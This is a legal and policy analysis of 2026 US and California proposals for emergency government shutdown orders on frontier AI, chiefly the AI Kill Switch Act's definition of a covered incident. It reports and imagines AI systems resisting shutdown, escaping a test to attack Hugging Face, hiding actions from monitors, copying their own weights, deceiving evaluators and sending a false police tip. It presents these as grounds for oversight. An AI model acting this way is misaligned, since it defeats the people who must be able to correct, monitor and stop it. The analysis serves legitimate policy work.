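# Harm thresholds and loss-of-control incidents as legal triggers for emergency government action on AI

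## Emergency triggers for AI: the basic ideas

A legal trigger is the event or finding that must exist before a government may use a given power. In AI policy, that power is usually the emergency order, a binding instruction to a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system at once, with review afterwards. Journalists and politicians call this a "kill switch", which is slightly misleading. Under the main American bill, Anadolu Agency explained, officials would send an order and the company would carry it out, perhaps starting with a milder step than a shutdown, such as limiting who may use the model. Officials themselves would have no button to press and no direct access to the developer's servers. The power therefore depends on the company's cooperation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out this weakness and raised the worry that future models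 might learn to get round the mechanism.

The laws and bills mostly concern frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. A common legal cut-off is training that used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. This limits shutdown powers, because a developer that switches off its own servers does not stop a copy running elsewhere. An AI agent is software built on such a model that carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, filling in forms or moving money, without a person supervising each step. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, restrict or stop it, although legal definitions differ.

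Most of the relevant texts date from 2026, and two events that summer explain much of the timing. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, and in July OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). On 23 July he and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and a separate bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had announced a revision a week earlier but had not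 published the text. Politico revealed on 16 October that Anthropic had drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, which the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described on 5 November as an early, private draft. California's government released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations have no legal force until the state legislature acts, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move on them in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

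### What a trigger is for

The main purpose of a trigger is to limit a strong power to events that the legislature has described in advance. Shutting down a widely used model cuts off everyone who relies on it, including hospitals, banks and small firms that have done nothing wrong, and it can cost the developer a lot of money. An official who could order a shutdown at will could also use that power to punish a company or favour its rival.

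The export controls of June 2026 show what happens when a government acts without an AI-specific trigger. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using that model and a second one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, and the department lifted the controls later that month. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* puts the suspension at nearly three weeks. The intervention may have been justified, but the government relied on export law, which fitted the problem so badly that a measure aimed at foreigners shut out Americans too. The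 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cited the episode as a reason for new legislation and called this use of export law awkward.

A trigger also helps companies prepare. A developer that knows which events can lead to an order can monitor for them, keep the right logs and decide beforehand who will act on an order. Its customers can arrange a fallback.

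A trigger also gives a judge reviewing an emergency order specific questions to answer, namely whether the defined event happened and whether officials had enough evidence to think so. Without a trigger, the two sides argue about much more general questions. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. Raul (2026), who had signed a brief on Anthropic's side, listed the company's claims in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. They included violations of free speech and due process, action beyond the government's legal authority, and arbitrary decision-making. These claims are mostly about the limits of government in general, and a court could decide several of them without considering whether an AI system had done anything dangerous.

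### Reports, emergency orders and liability

One incident can have several legal consequences, which people often confuse. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to process payments, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts and continues after staff withdraw its permissions. A reporting duty would oblige the developer to tell an authority what happened, but would not by itself allow the authority to stop the agent. An emergency order would oblige the developer to disable the agent immediately. Liability would come later, perhaps years later, when a court decides who must compensate the customers.

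Reporting an incident takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, but it helps the authority learn which failures keep recurring. A reporting duty can therefore sensibly have a low threshold and cover events that harmed nobody. The voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies published in October 2026 takes this approach. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" under that guidance counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, and that the agencies also want reports of near misses. According to Moran's announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Act would similarly require developers to report certain events within seven days, including attempts by a model to resist shutdown.

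Under California's existing law, SB 53 of 2025, developers must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a high bar. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The November report recommends cutting the 15 days to 48 hours.

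An emergency order is far more burdensome than a report, and much of the burden falls on bystanders, which argues for a higher threshold. But an order is useful only early, while there is still harm to prevent and the evidence is probably incomplete. If the bank's agent has stopped and the developer has fixed the fault, the incident may well justify a report and a lawsuit, but an order would prevent nothing further. The threshold for an order therefore has to account for urgency as well as seriousness, because a small loss that is growing by the hour may be a stronger case for an order than a very large loss that is over.

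Courts deciding liability are under no such time pressure. They can wait for evidence, hear experts from both sides and work out what caused the harm, so it is reasonable to demand firm proof of causation. There is no obvious reason to demand a large amount of harm, since courts routinely compensate people for small injuries. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025) notes that California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would nevertheless have held companies liable only for "mass casualties" or for damage above $500 million. It describes this rule as more modest than those in other industries.

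In practice, liability for AI harms is separate from the power to shut AI down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the week of the November report. Yet the state currently has no power to order an AI model shut down, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Congress is also treating liability separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

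The three thresholds interact, and not always helpfully. An authority will often learn from a report that it has grounds for an order, so a high reporting threshold can leave an emergency power unused. Liability gives developers a reason not to report. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. This seems a good reason not to use one threshold for everything. Reporting catastrophic harm comes close to conceding the central fact of a lawsuit, while reporting a near miss concedes much less. If developers must report only catastrophic harm, their lawyers will read the definition as narrowly as they can.

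Some texts also require developers to keep their models in a state where someone can shut them down. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a duty of this kind, and so did SB 1047. An early version of SB 53 required only disclosure of shutdown capability, according to a second analysis by the California State Assembly. The duty applies all the time and needs no incident to trigger it, but an emergency order is of little use without it.

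### Three families of trigger

A legislature can define the triggering event by what an AI system does, by how much harm has resulted, or by how likely harm is. Many definitions combine these, but each is easier to understand on its own.

A **conduct trigger** depends on how an AI system behaves. Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to schedule its lorries. An engineer tells the agent to shut down, but it blocks the command and carries on scheduling. The lorries run on time and nobody is hurt, but the government could already act because the agent resisted shutdown. Officials can therefore step in before any damage occurs, while still responding to something that has happened. However, the conduct is hard to define. Ordinary programs also ignore commands when they freeze, and a definition that covered every program that fails to close would be far too broad. Most of the evidence will also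 be in the developer's own logs, so the government depends on the developer to find out about an incident.

A **harm threshold** lets the government act once an AI system has caused a set amount of harm. Suppose the law sets the threshold at ten deaths, and a group of hospitals uses an AI system to calculate drug doses. If ten patients die of overdoses, the government may act. A number is easy to understand, and a company cannot easily dispute that ten people have died. It can dispute the cause, since the system may have given the wrong dose, a nurse may have misread the screen, or a pump may have failed. The more basic problem is that the government cannot act after nine deaths, even if other patients are still at risk.

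An **imminent-risk trigger** depends on a prediction of harm. Suppose investigators find that a group is using a frontier model to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply within days. Nobody has died, and the model has done only what its users asked, so triggers based on deaths or on a model's disobedience would not apply. The strongest argument for an imminent-risk trigger is that it lets the government respond to human misuse before anyone is harmed. But officials must act on a forecast, which is easier to get wrong or manipulate than a death count. Much therefore depends on how strong the evidence must be, how soon counts as imminent, and who decides.

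The AI Kill Switch Act draws on the first two families, allowing an order on grounds of either conduct or harm. The FRONTIER Act uses the third, with a power to suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). California's report also relies on imminent risk, but it includes a serious risk of losing human control, for which conduct can serve as evidence. Several texts also use harm figures, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion, to set how severe the predicted event must be.

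### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. The first is to fire when there is no real danger. For example, the government might take down a model that thousands of other firms are using, then learn that the haulage agent blocked the command because of a trivial bug. Besides the direct harm, an error like this makes companies more reluctant to report the next incident and officials more reluctant to act on it.

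A trigger can also fail to fire when the danger is real. Sometimes the definition is too narrow. CalMatters reports that advocates of tighter regulation make this complaint about SB 53 and want a lower reporting threshold that would cover more incidents like the hackings of summer 2026. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths, so a trigger that required harm on that scale would not have fired on any of them. An exclusion can have the same effect. The Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own test, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing (deliberate trials of a model under controlled conditions) from its trigger.

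In other cases the definition is adequate, but nobody knows that an event has met it. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The tip caused no serious harm, but an emergency power is no help during two months when neither the developer nor the government knows about the problem.

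With the same evidence, a lower threshold for emergency action produces more false alarms and fewer missed emergencies. Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that shutting down a model for a week would cost $100 million and would certainly prevent a feared harm that would cost $10 billion. Officials who consider only expected cost should then order the shutdown whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million. If disabling a single capability would give the same protection for $10 million, the chance of harm needed to justify acting falls to 0.1 per cent.

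Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely for a real AI system, which is partly why legislators rely on observable events, such as a blocked command or a number of deaths. The calculation does show why milder measures matter, since an authority that can only shut a model down completely needs much better evidence than one that can begin with a partial restriction. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a graduated response, and California's report recommends that officials use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger has passed.

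Court review also limits the damage from a wrongful order, because the company can challenge it and has a strong incentive to do so. It does much less to correct failures to act, because American courts seldom force an agency to use an emergency power it has chosen not to use, and the people at risk may not know there was anything to challenge.

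## The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 allowing the Secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to send an AI company an emergency order once a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition of a covered incident therefore determines which events could trigger an order.

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) posted by Lieu's office is dated 13 July. The House's official record shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Between those dates, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems (16 July) and OpenAI acknowledged that its models were involved (21 July). The sponsors had therefore drafted a definition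 before the public knew about the attack. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relayed the concern that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the dates are evidence against that. They may also explain why the wording fits the attack awkwardly, although the sponsors cited the attack when they announced the bill.

### Which models and companies are in scope

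Before using the power, an official would have to check that it covers both the model and the company. The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The Secretary determines those prices. The developer's actual spending doesn't matter, so a company that trains models on its own chips cannot avoid coverage by showing that it spent less.

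Unlike a threshold in computing operations, a threshold in dollars covers a different amount of computing as prices change. If cloud prices halve, a developer can do twice as much computing for $100 million and stay out of scope. The draft also does not specify which day's prices count. If officials use prices on the day of the incident, an old model could drop out of scope because computing had become cheaper, even though it was still serving the same customers. The word "developed" also leaves some doubt about whether the $100 million includes only the final training run or also the experiments and failed runs before it.

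The company must be a "covered entity", which means it must meet three requirements. It must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to third parties, for example through a hosted service. It and its affiliates must together have drawn at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* treats the $500 million and $100 million tests as alternatives, but the draft requires both. If either test were enough, a start-up that had trained an expensive model and sold nothing would be covered.

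The definition does not require the company to have developed the model, so a cloud provider that earns enough from reselling another firm's model could apparently also receive an order. The bank in the earlier example, which uses an AI agent for its own payments, could not receive one because it does not offer the technology to anyone else. DHS would have to order the developer or the cloud provider to cut off the bank's access.

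Read literally, these requirements exclude some worrying cases. A laboratory that kept its models entirely in-house would be out of scope no matter what the models did. A company whose first product earned $2 billion in 2027 would not be in scope until 1 January 2028.

It is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased model at a large company. The offering and revenue requirements are part of the definition of the company, and the definition of covered technology does not mention release. A company that sells one expensive model and earns enough from it is therefore a covered entity, and DHS's power arguably extends to every covered technology it operates, including unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast, however, describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude unreleased models.

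The phrase "such technology" is the obstacle to this broader reading, because it could tie all three requirements to one model at a time. A newly released model would then be exempt until the following January at the earliest, because it had no revenue in the previous year. A court would probably hesitate to adopt this narrow reading, because developers now replace their leading models within months and many of the models the bill is aimed at would be exempt.

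The sponsors' statements do not settle the point. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack, in which one of the models was unreleased, but the same sentence refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model. In a television interview on 6 August, which his website reproduces as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu described a power that applies once a company has completed its model and a serious flaw turns up. A model can be complete without being on sale, so his description fits the broader reading slightly better. That description does not obviously cover a model that misbehaves during training.

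Lieu also accepted in that interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is probably because the definition refers to technology offered through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and a download is arguably none of these. A company that published a model's weights and also ran a large paid service on it could still be covered for the copies it ran itself.

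DHS could close many of these gaps without new legislation. The bill requires the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. CISA would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance military or weapons-related AI, and how developers make model weights available. It could use these updates to cover a laboratory with no revenue.

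The draft bill gives CISA no power to redefine a covered incident, although Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which security incidents the bill covers. CISA could publish guidance on how it understands the term, but only Congress could change the wording if it turned out to be too narrow or too broad.

### The four limbs

The definition has four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs. Any one of them is enough:

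1. There is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
2. The technology behaves in a way that "a developer or operator" did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages.
3. The technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

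The draft gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario: the system disobeys its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces these examples, so other cases can qualify.

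The limb on shutdown instructions is broader than it looks because it does not specify who must interfere, unlike the concealment limb, which refers to concealment by the technology itself. An engineer who secretly disconnected the shutdown mechanism would therefore seem to trigger it, even if the model had behaved perfectly. That may be sensible, since nobody could then stop the model if it did misbehave.

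It is less clear whether a software fault is enough. A frozen program interferes with a shutdown command in a loose sense. But courts often interpret a word by the words around it, and "sabotage" suggests that someone or something has actively worked against the instruction. On that reading, an ordinary crash would not count, and the haulage agent that blocked its shutdown command would be a borderline case if the cause was a trivial bug.

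The concealment limb is narrower in one respect, because the model must hide something from a "mechanism". Lying to an employee in conversation might therefore not count unless that employee was part of the monitoring arrangements. The limb is otherwise very broad, because it covers any action, however trivial. An agent that deleted a record of a harmless mistake before the monitoring software could read it would arguably meet the definition.

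All four limbs apply only outside red-teaming and other structured testing. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws, but it does not define "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident that began inside a test. The most natural argument for coverage is that a model that has left the controlled environment is no longer inside the test, whatever the developer intended. But the developer may still be running the evaluation after the model gets out, and could argue that everything the model did was part of it.

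### What the numbers add

Only one limb of the definition requires any harm, so its thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million matter only when no other limb applies. For example, a grid operator might use an AI system to balance electricity supply across several cities and instruct it to keep costs down. The system switches off a line at a bad moment, causing a blackout that costs local businesses $150 million. Nobody intended the blackout, but the system was pursuing the goal its operator had set. It disobeyed no instruction and hid nothing, and nobody had told it to shut down, so only the harm limb applies. If the damage had been $90 million, the Act would have given DHS no power to respond.

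The result changes if the operator had instructed the system to keep that line open. Electricity is critical infrastructure, and disobeying an operator's instructions in critical infrastructure is one of the listed examples of loss of control, so officials could probably act before the system caused any financial loss. The harm thresholds therefore matter mainly for accidents in which a system followed its instructions and still caused harm.

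A company challenging an order could reasonably object that this reading of the loss-of-control limb is too broad. Courts try to interpret a statute so that no part of it is redundant. If almost any unwanted behaviour counted as the pursuit of an unintended goal, the thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million would hardly ever matter, and Congress would have had little reason to include them. The company could argue that Congress meant ordinary malfunctions to fall under the harm limb, with its high thresholds, and reserved loss of control for something more serious. On this view, the four examples only illustrate how a system might pursue a goal of its own, and disobedience without such a goal is not enough. The wording, in which a system pursues an unintended goal "including with respect to" the examples, is compatible with both interpretations. The choice between them depends largely on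 what a "goal" is and whose intention counts, which the draft does not define.

Some summaries describe the trigger differently from the draft. Yona lists any threat to national security as a ground for an order. In the bill, national security is something CISA must consider when it updates the scope, and a security threat that met none of the four limbs would not be a covered incident. The sponsors' announcement describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". This is narrower than the draft, because three of the four limbs require no harm, but also broader, because the draft does not allow an order merely because a system could cause catastrophe.

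### Deliberate misuse

The harm limb may cover deliberate misuse by customers as well as accidents. If a criminal group used a frontier model to disable a hospital's computers and eleven patients died, the group would have intended the model's conduct but the developer would not. The draft requires only that the conduct be unintended by "a developer or operator". If the developer's lack of intention is enough, this kind of misuse counts.

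The best argument against this interpretation is that in ordinary English, "unintended by A or B" often means that neither of them intended it. If the group ran the system itself, the group might count as the operator, and its intention would then take the case outside the definition. Another possible argument is that the rest of the definition concerns systems that escape or resist human direction, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions does neither. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack in Reason, describing a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it".

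The broader interpretation nevertheless seems more likely, at least for ordinary customers. The draft requires companies to notify each "operator or user" about an order, which implies that a user is not necessarily an operator. If so, a customer's bad intention would not matter. Lieu's office also described the bill as covering models with "insufficient guardrails", and weak guardrails are mostly a problem because people exploit them.

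Even so, the bill would do little against misuse until serious harm had occurred. In the earlier example of the plot to poison a water supply, an official might call the plan a loss-of-control scenario because the developer did not intend it, but this would stretch the term a long way. Without that reading, DHS would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

### An incident that "has occurred"

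This problem with misuse is part of a wider question about timing. The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", but another part of the bill describes graduated measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of one.

The bill lists the graduated measures among the things the Secretary must consider when making rules about the technical abilities companies have to maintain. A company might therefore have to be able to slow a model down at the first sign of danger, even though the government would have no power to order it to do so. Elsewhere the bill allows the Attorney General to go to court over a violation that "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". The emergency power has no similar wording about future events, which suggests that the drafters left it out on purpose.

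Supporters of early action have two replies. First, the bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident. Identifying these accounts would be of little use to the Secretary if companies could ignore the warning. DHS could perhaps write rules that require companies to act on such warnings, and penalise those that do not. Second, the past tense matters less than it seems. Three limbs of the definition require no harm, so an incident will often "have occurred" well before anyone is hurt. For example, a model triggers the power as soon as it hides its actions from a monitor.

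Both replies are partly persuasive, but the first is inferred from a list of technical requirements, and a company facing a shutdown would surely contest it. The second holds for systems that disobey people, but not for systems that obey someone who misuses them. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said in the sponsors' announcement that it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Adding "or is about to occur" to the emergency power would bring the draft closer to that description.

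### From the finding to the order

The Secretary makes the determination through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* describes all three officials as gaining the authority to order a shutdown, but the draft requires only that the Secretary consult the other two. The draft does not specify how certain the Secretary must be. To establish the facts, DHS could demand documents, take testimony under oath and investigate abroad where the law permits.

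The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require the company to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the technology down. The list is not exhaustive, so DHS could presumably order a slowdown too. The agent that deleted a record of a harmless mistake may have caused a covered incident, but the deletion would hardly justify a national shutdown. The bill's low bar for conduct is tolerable only if officials and judges take the proportionality requirement seriously.

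A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatically recorded data about how it has been running. The order therefore stops the model without destroying it or the evidence investigators need. The company must also tell operators and users how the order affects them, as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. The draft sets no expiration date for orders.

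A company could petition the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours of receiving it, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order. The draft does not give the same rights to the hospitals, banks and other customers that lose access.

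Violating the Act could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of violations would cost $500 million, as much as the smallest covered company earned from its model in a year. Before imposing a penalty, DHS must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and it must consider factors such as the company's good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

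The draft's grace period may create a serious loophole. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that the failure was a technical defect and that the company had 30 days to fix it. The more sensible reading is that "technical" has its legal meaning of a mere formality, such as a missing signature, because the same sentence also excuses trivial violations. But in a law about technology, readers could easily take "technical defect" to mean an engineering fault. The drafters could remove the doubt by excluding emergency orders from the grace period.

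### One definition for reports and orders

Companies would have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it, so the Act uses the same definition for reports and orders. The three limbs that don't require harm suit reporting well. The harm limb does not, because companies would not have to report an accident that killed nine people unless it also caused enough damage or met another limb.

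Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a company's report in an emergency, but DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident from a victim, a journalist or another agency. Victims, however, would notice an incident only after it had hurt someone outside the company. If a model has hidden something from an internal monitor, DHS may first learn of it from the report. The bill would exempt non-public information in the reports from freedom-of-information requests, which might make companies somewhat more candid.

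The power to issue orders seems to take effect on enactment, but the duties to report and to maintain a shutdown capability depend on rules that DHS has 90 days to make. Until DHS makes those rules, it could order a company to shut down a model even though no rule yet requires the company to be able to do so.

### The bill since July

The bill appears to have had no published amendments and no hearing in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four other AI bills that the committee promoted in November, none of which would let DHS shut down a private developer's model. One would create a board with no regulatory power to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Another would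 help federal agencies monitor and shut off AI agents on their own networks.

There also appears to be no Senate version. The nearest equivalent, the AI Emergency Button Act of Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. This avoids having to define a trigger for government action, but it gives the government no power to act when a company will not. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, which needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not require this, because of its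 cost and revenue tests, although an order against the underlying model could still disable the doctors' software. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's on 24 September.

Outside Congress, much of the criticism concerns the trigger. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what they may shut off and when they would be justified in doing so. Lieu's bill establishes who decides and is fairly specific about the available measures, so the complaint applies most strongly to when a shutdown would be justified. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could do economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without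 clear standards. Thierer, writing in *Reason*, considers any government kill switch over an information technology dangerous, however well drafted, because an administration might abuse it. He also doubts that DHS could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. A proposed "internet kill switch" failed after 2010 partly because of similar fears about free speech, according to *Reason*.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the session that follows the November elections. If it has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and their party will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the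 Senate. Reintroduction would also allow changes to the July wording. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast, and he has told industry that he would reject any law that stops states from setting stricter standards.

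## Defining loss of control and unintended conduct

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the idea of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, but does not explain how to recognise one. If its sponsors rewrite the bill in 2027, they can borrow from several other descriptions of AI systems that people cannot control. Most of these come from reporting laws or research, where the wording would not lead an official to shut down a widely used model.

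### Conduct triggers in other laws and bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Moran introduced in June, contains the most detailed list of conduct. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers, giving particular weight to whether a model can engage in the listed conduct. A covered developer would have to report "reportable activity" within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred, and sooner if serious harm was imminent or under way.

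The list starts with resistance to control. A developer would have to report a model that attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, bypass safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or gain unauthorised access to tools and systems. This category also covers anything else that undermines operators' ability to "reliably control the model". An attempt would be reportable even if it failed.

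The bill also covers the theft of model weights, including attempts by a model itself to copy out weights. Three more categories concern what a model can do: help with serious cyberattacks, help people obtain chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or greatly speed up AI research without prompting. The word "activity" fits these categories poorly, because a model can have a dangerous ability and never use it. They make sense in a reporting law, since the government may want to know about such a model before anyone misuses it, but they would be much too broad as grounds for an emergency order.

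The bill's most unusual clause covers near misses. A developer would have to report a listed incident or harm that did not happen if it was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was averted only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances include the actions of a third party and a user's lack of ability or intention to do harm. For instance, if a model gives a student workable instructions for making a nerve agent and the student, who was merely curious, deletes them, the developer should report the incident because its safeguards played no part in preventing harm.

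The word "only" narrows this clause considerably. If four safeguards fail and a fifth stops the incident, the near-miss clause does not apply, although the model's attempt may still be reportable. This limit is partly sensible, because without it Commerce would receive a report every time a filter blocked a dangerous request. But four failures in a row are surely worth knowing about, and a developer can nearly always argue that one of its precautions helped. The drafters could instead require a report whenever only one safeguard remained.

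Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. However, agencies could still use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and Commerce could share it with them. If Congress passed both bills, a report under this one could lead to an order under the Kill Switch Act. The public safety exception seems to fit an emergency order well, though the developer might object that an order is a form of regulation.

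The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much terser. It lists "loss of control of such model" (a frontier model) as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred, even if nobody had been harmed.

A court would have to give the phrase its ordinary meaning and look for clues elsewhere in the bill. The nearest clue is the definition of catastrophic risk, which mentions a model evading the control of its developer "or a user". This suggests that a loss of control can be partial, because a model might evade a user while the developer could still switch it off. But if the wording is taken literally, a model also evades a user's control when it refuses to help a criminal, even though its developer wanted it to refuse.

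California's SB 53 uses similar wording but requires injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the relevant condition as loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), written after the bill became law, confirms the injury requirement. Goodwin's version has "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", but the difference hardly matters because developers must report only incidents that involve their frontier models. One injured person is enough to meet this condition, but financial loss does not count, so an agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts would not meet it.

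SB 53 has a separate provision for deception that does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act contains a nearly identical provision.

SB 53 requires injury for some incidents where the FRONTIER Act does not, because of a political compromise in Sacramento. According to the committee, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 partly by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The FRONTIER Act drops that limit for loss of control and for unauthorised access to model weights. The rest of the wording is so close that a court would probably conclude the federal sponsors left out the injury requirement on purpose.

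The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. The code defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). This definition is easier to test than the Kill Switch Act's wording because it concerns what people can do, not the model's goals. An inspector can give the model an instruction and watch what happens. But "reliably" is hard to apply, since every current model sometimes fails to follow instructions. The code partly deals with this by covering only "systemic" risks, which have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely.

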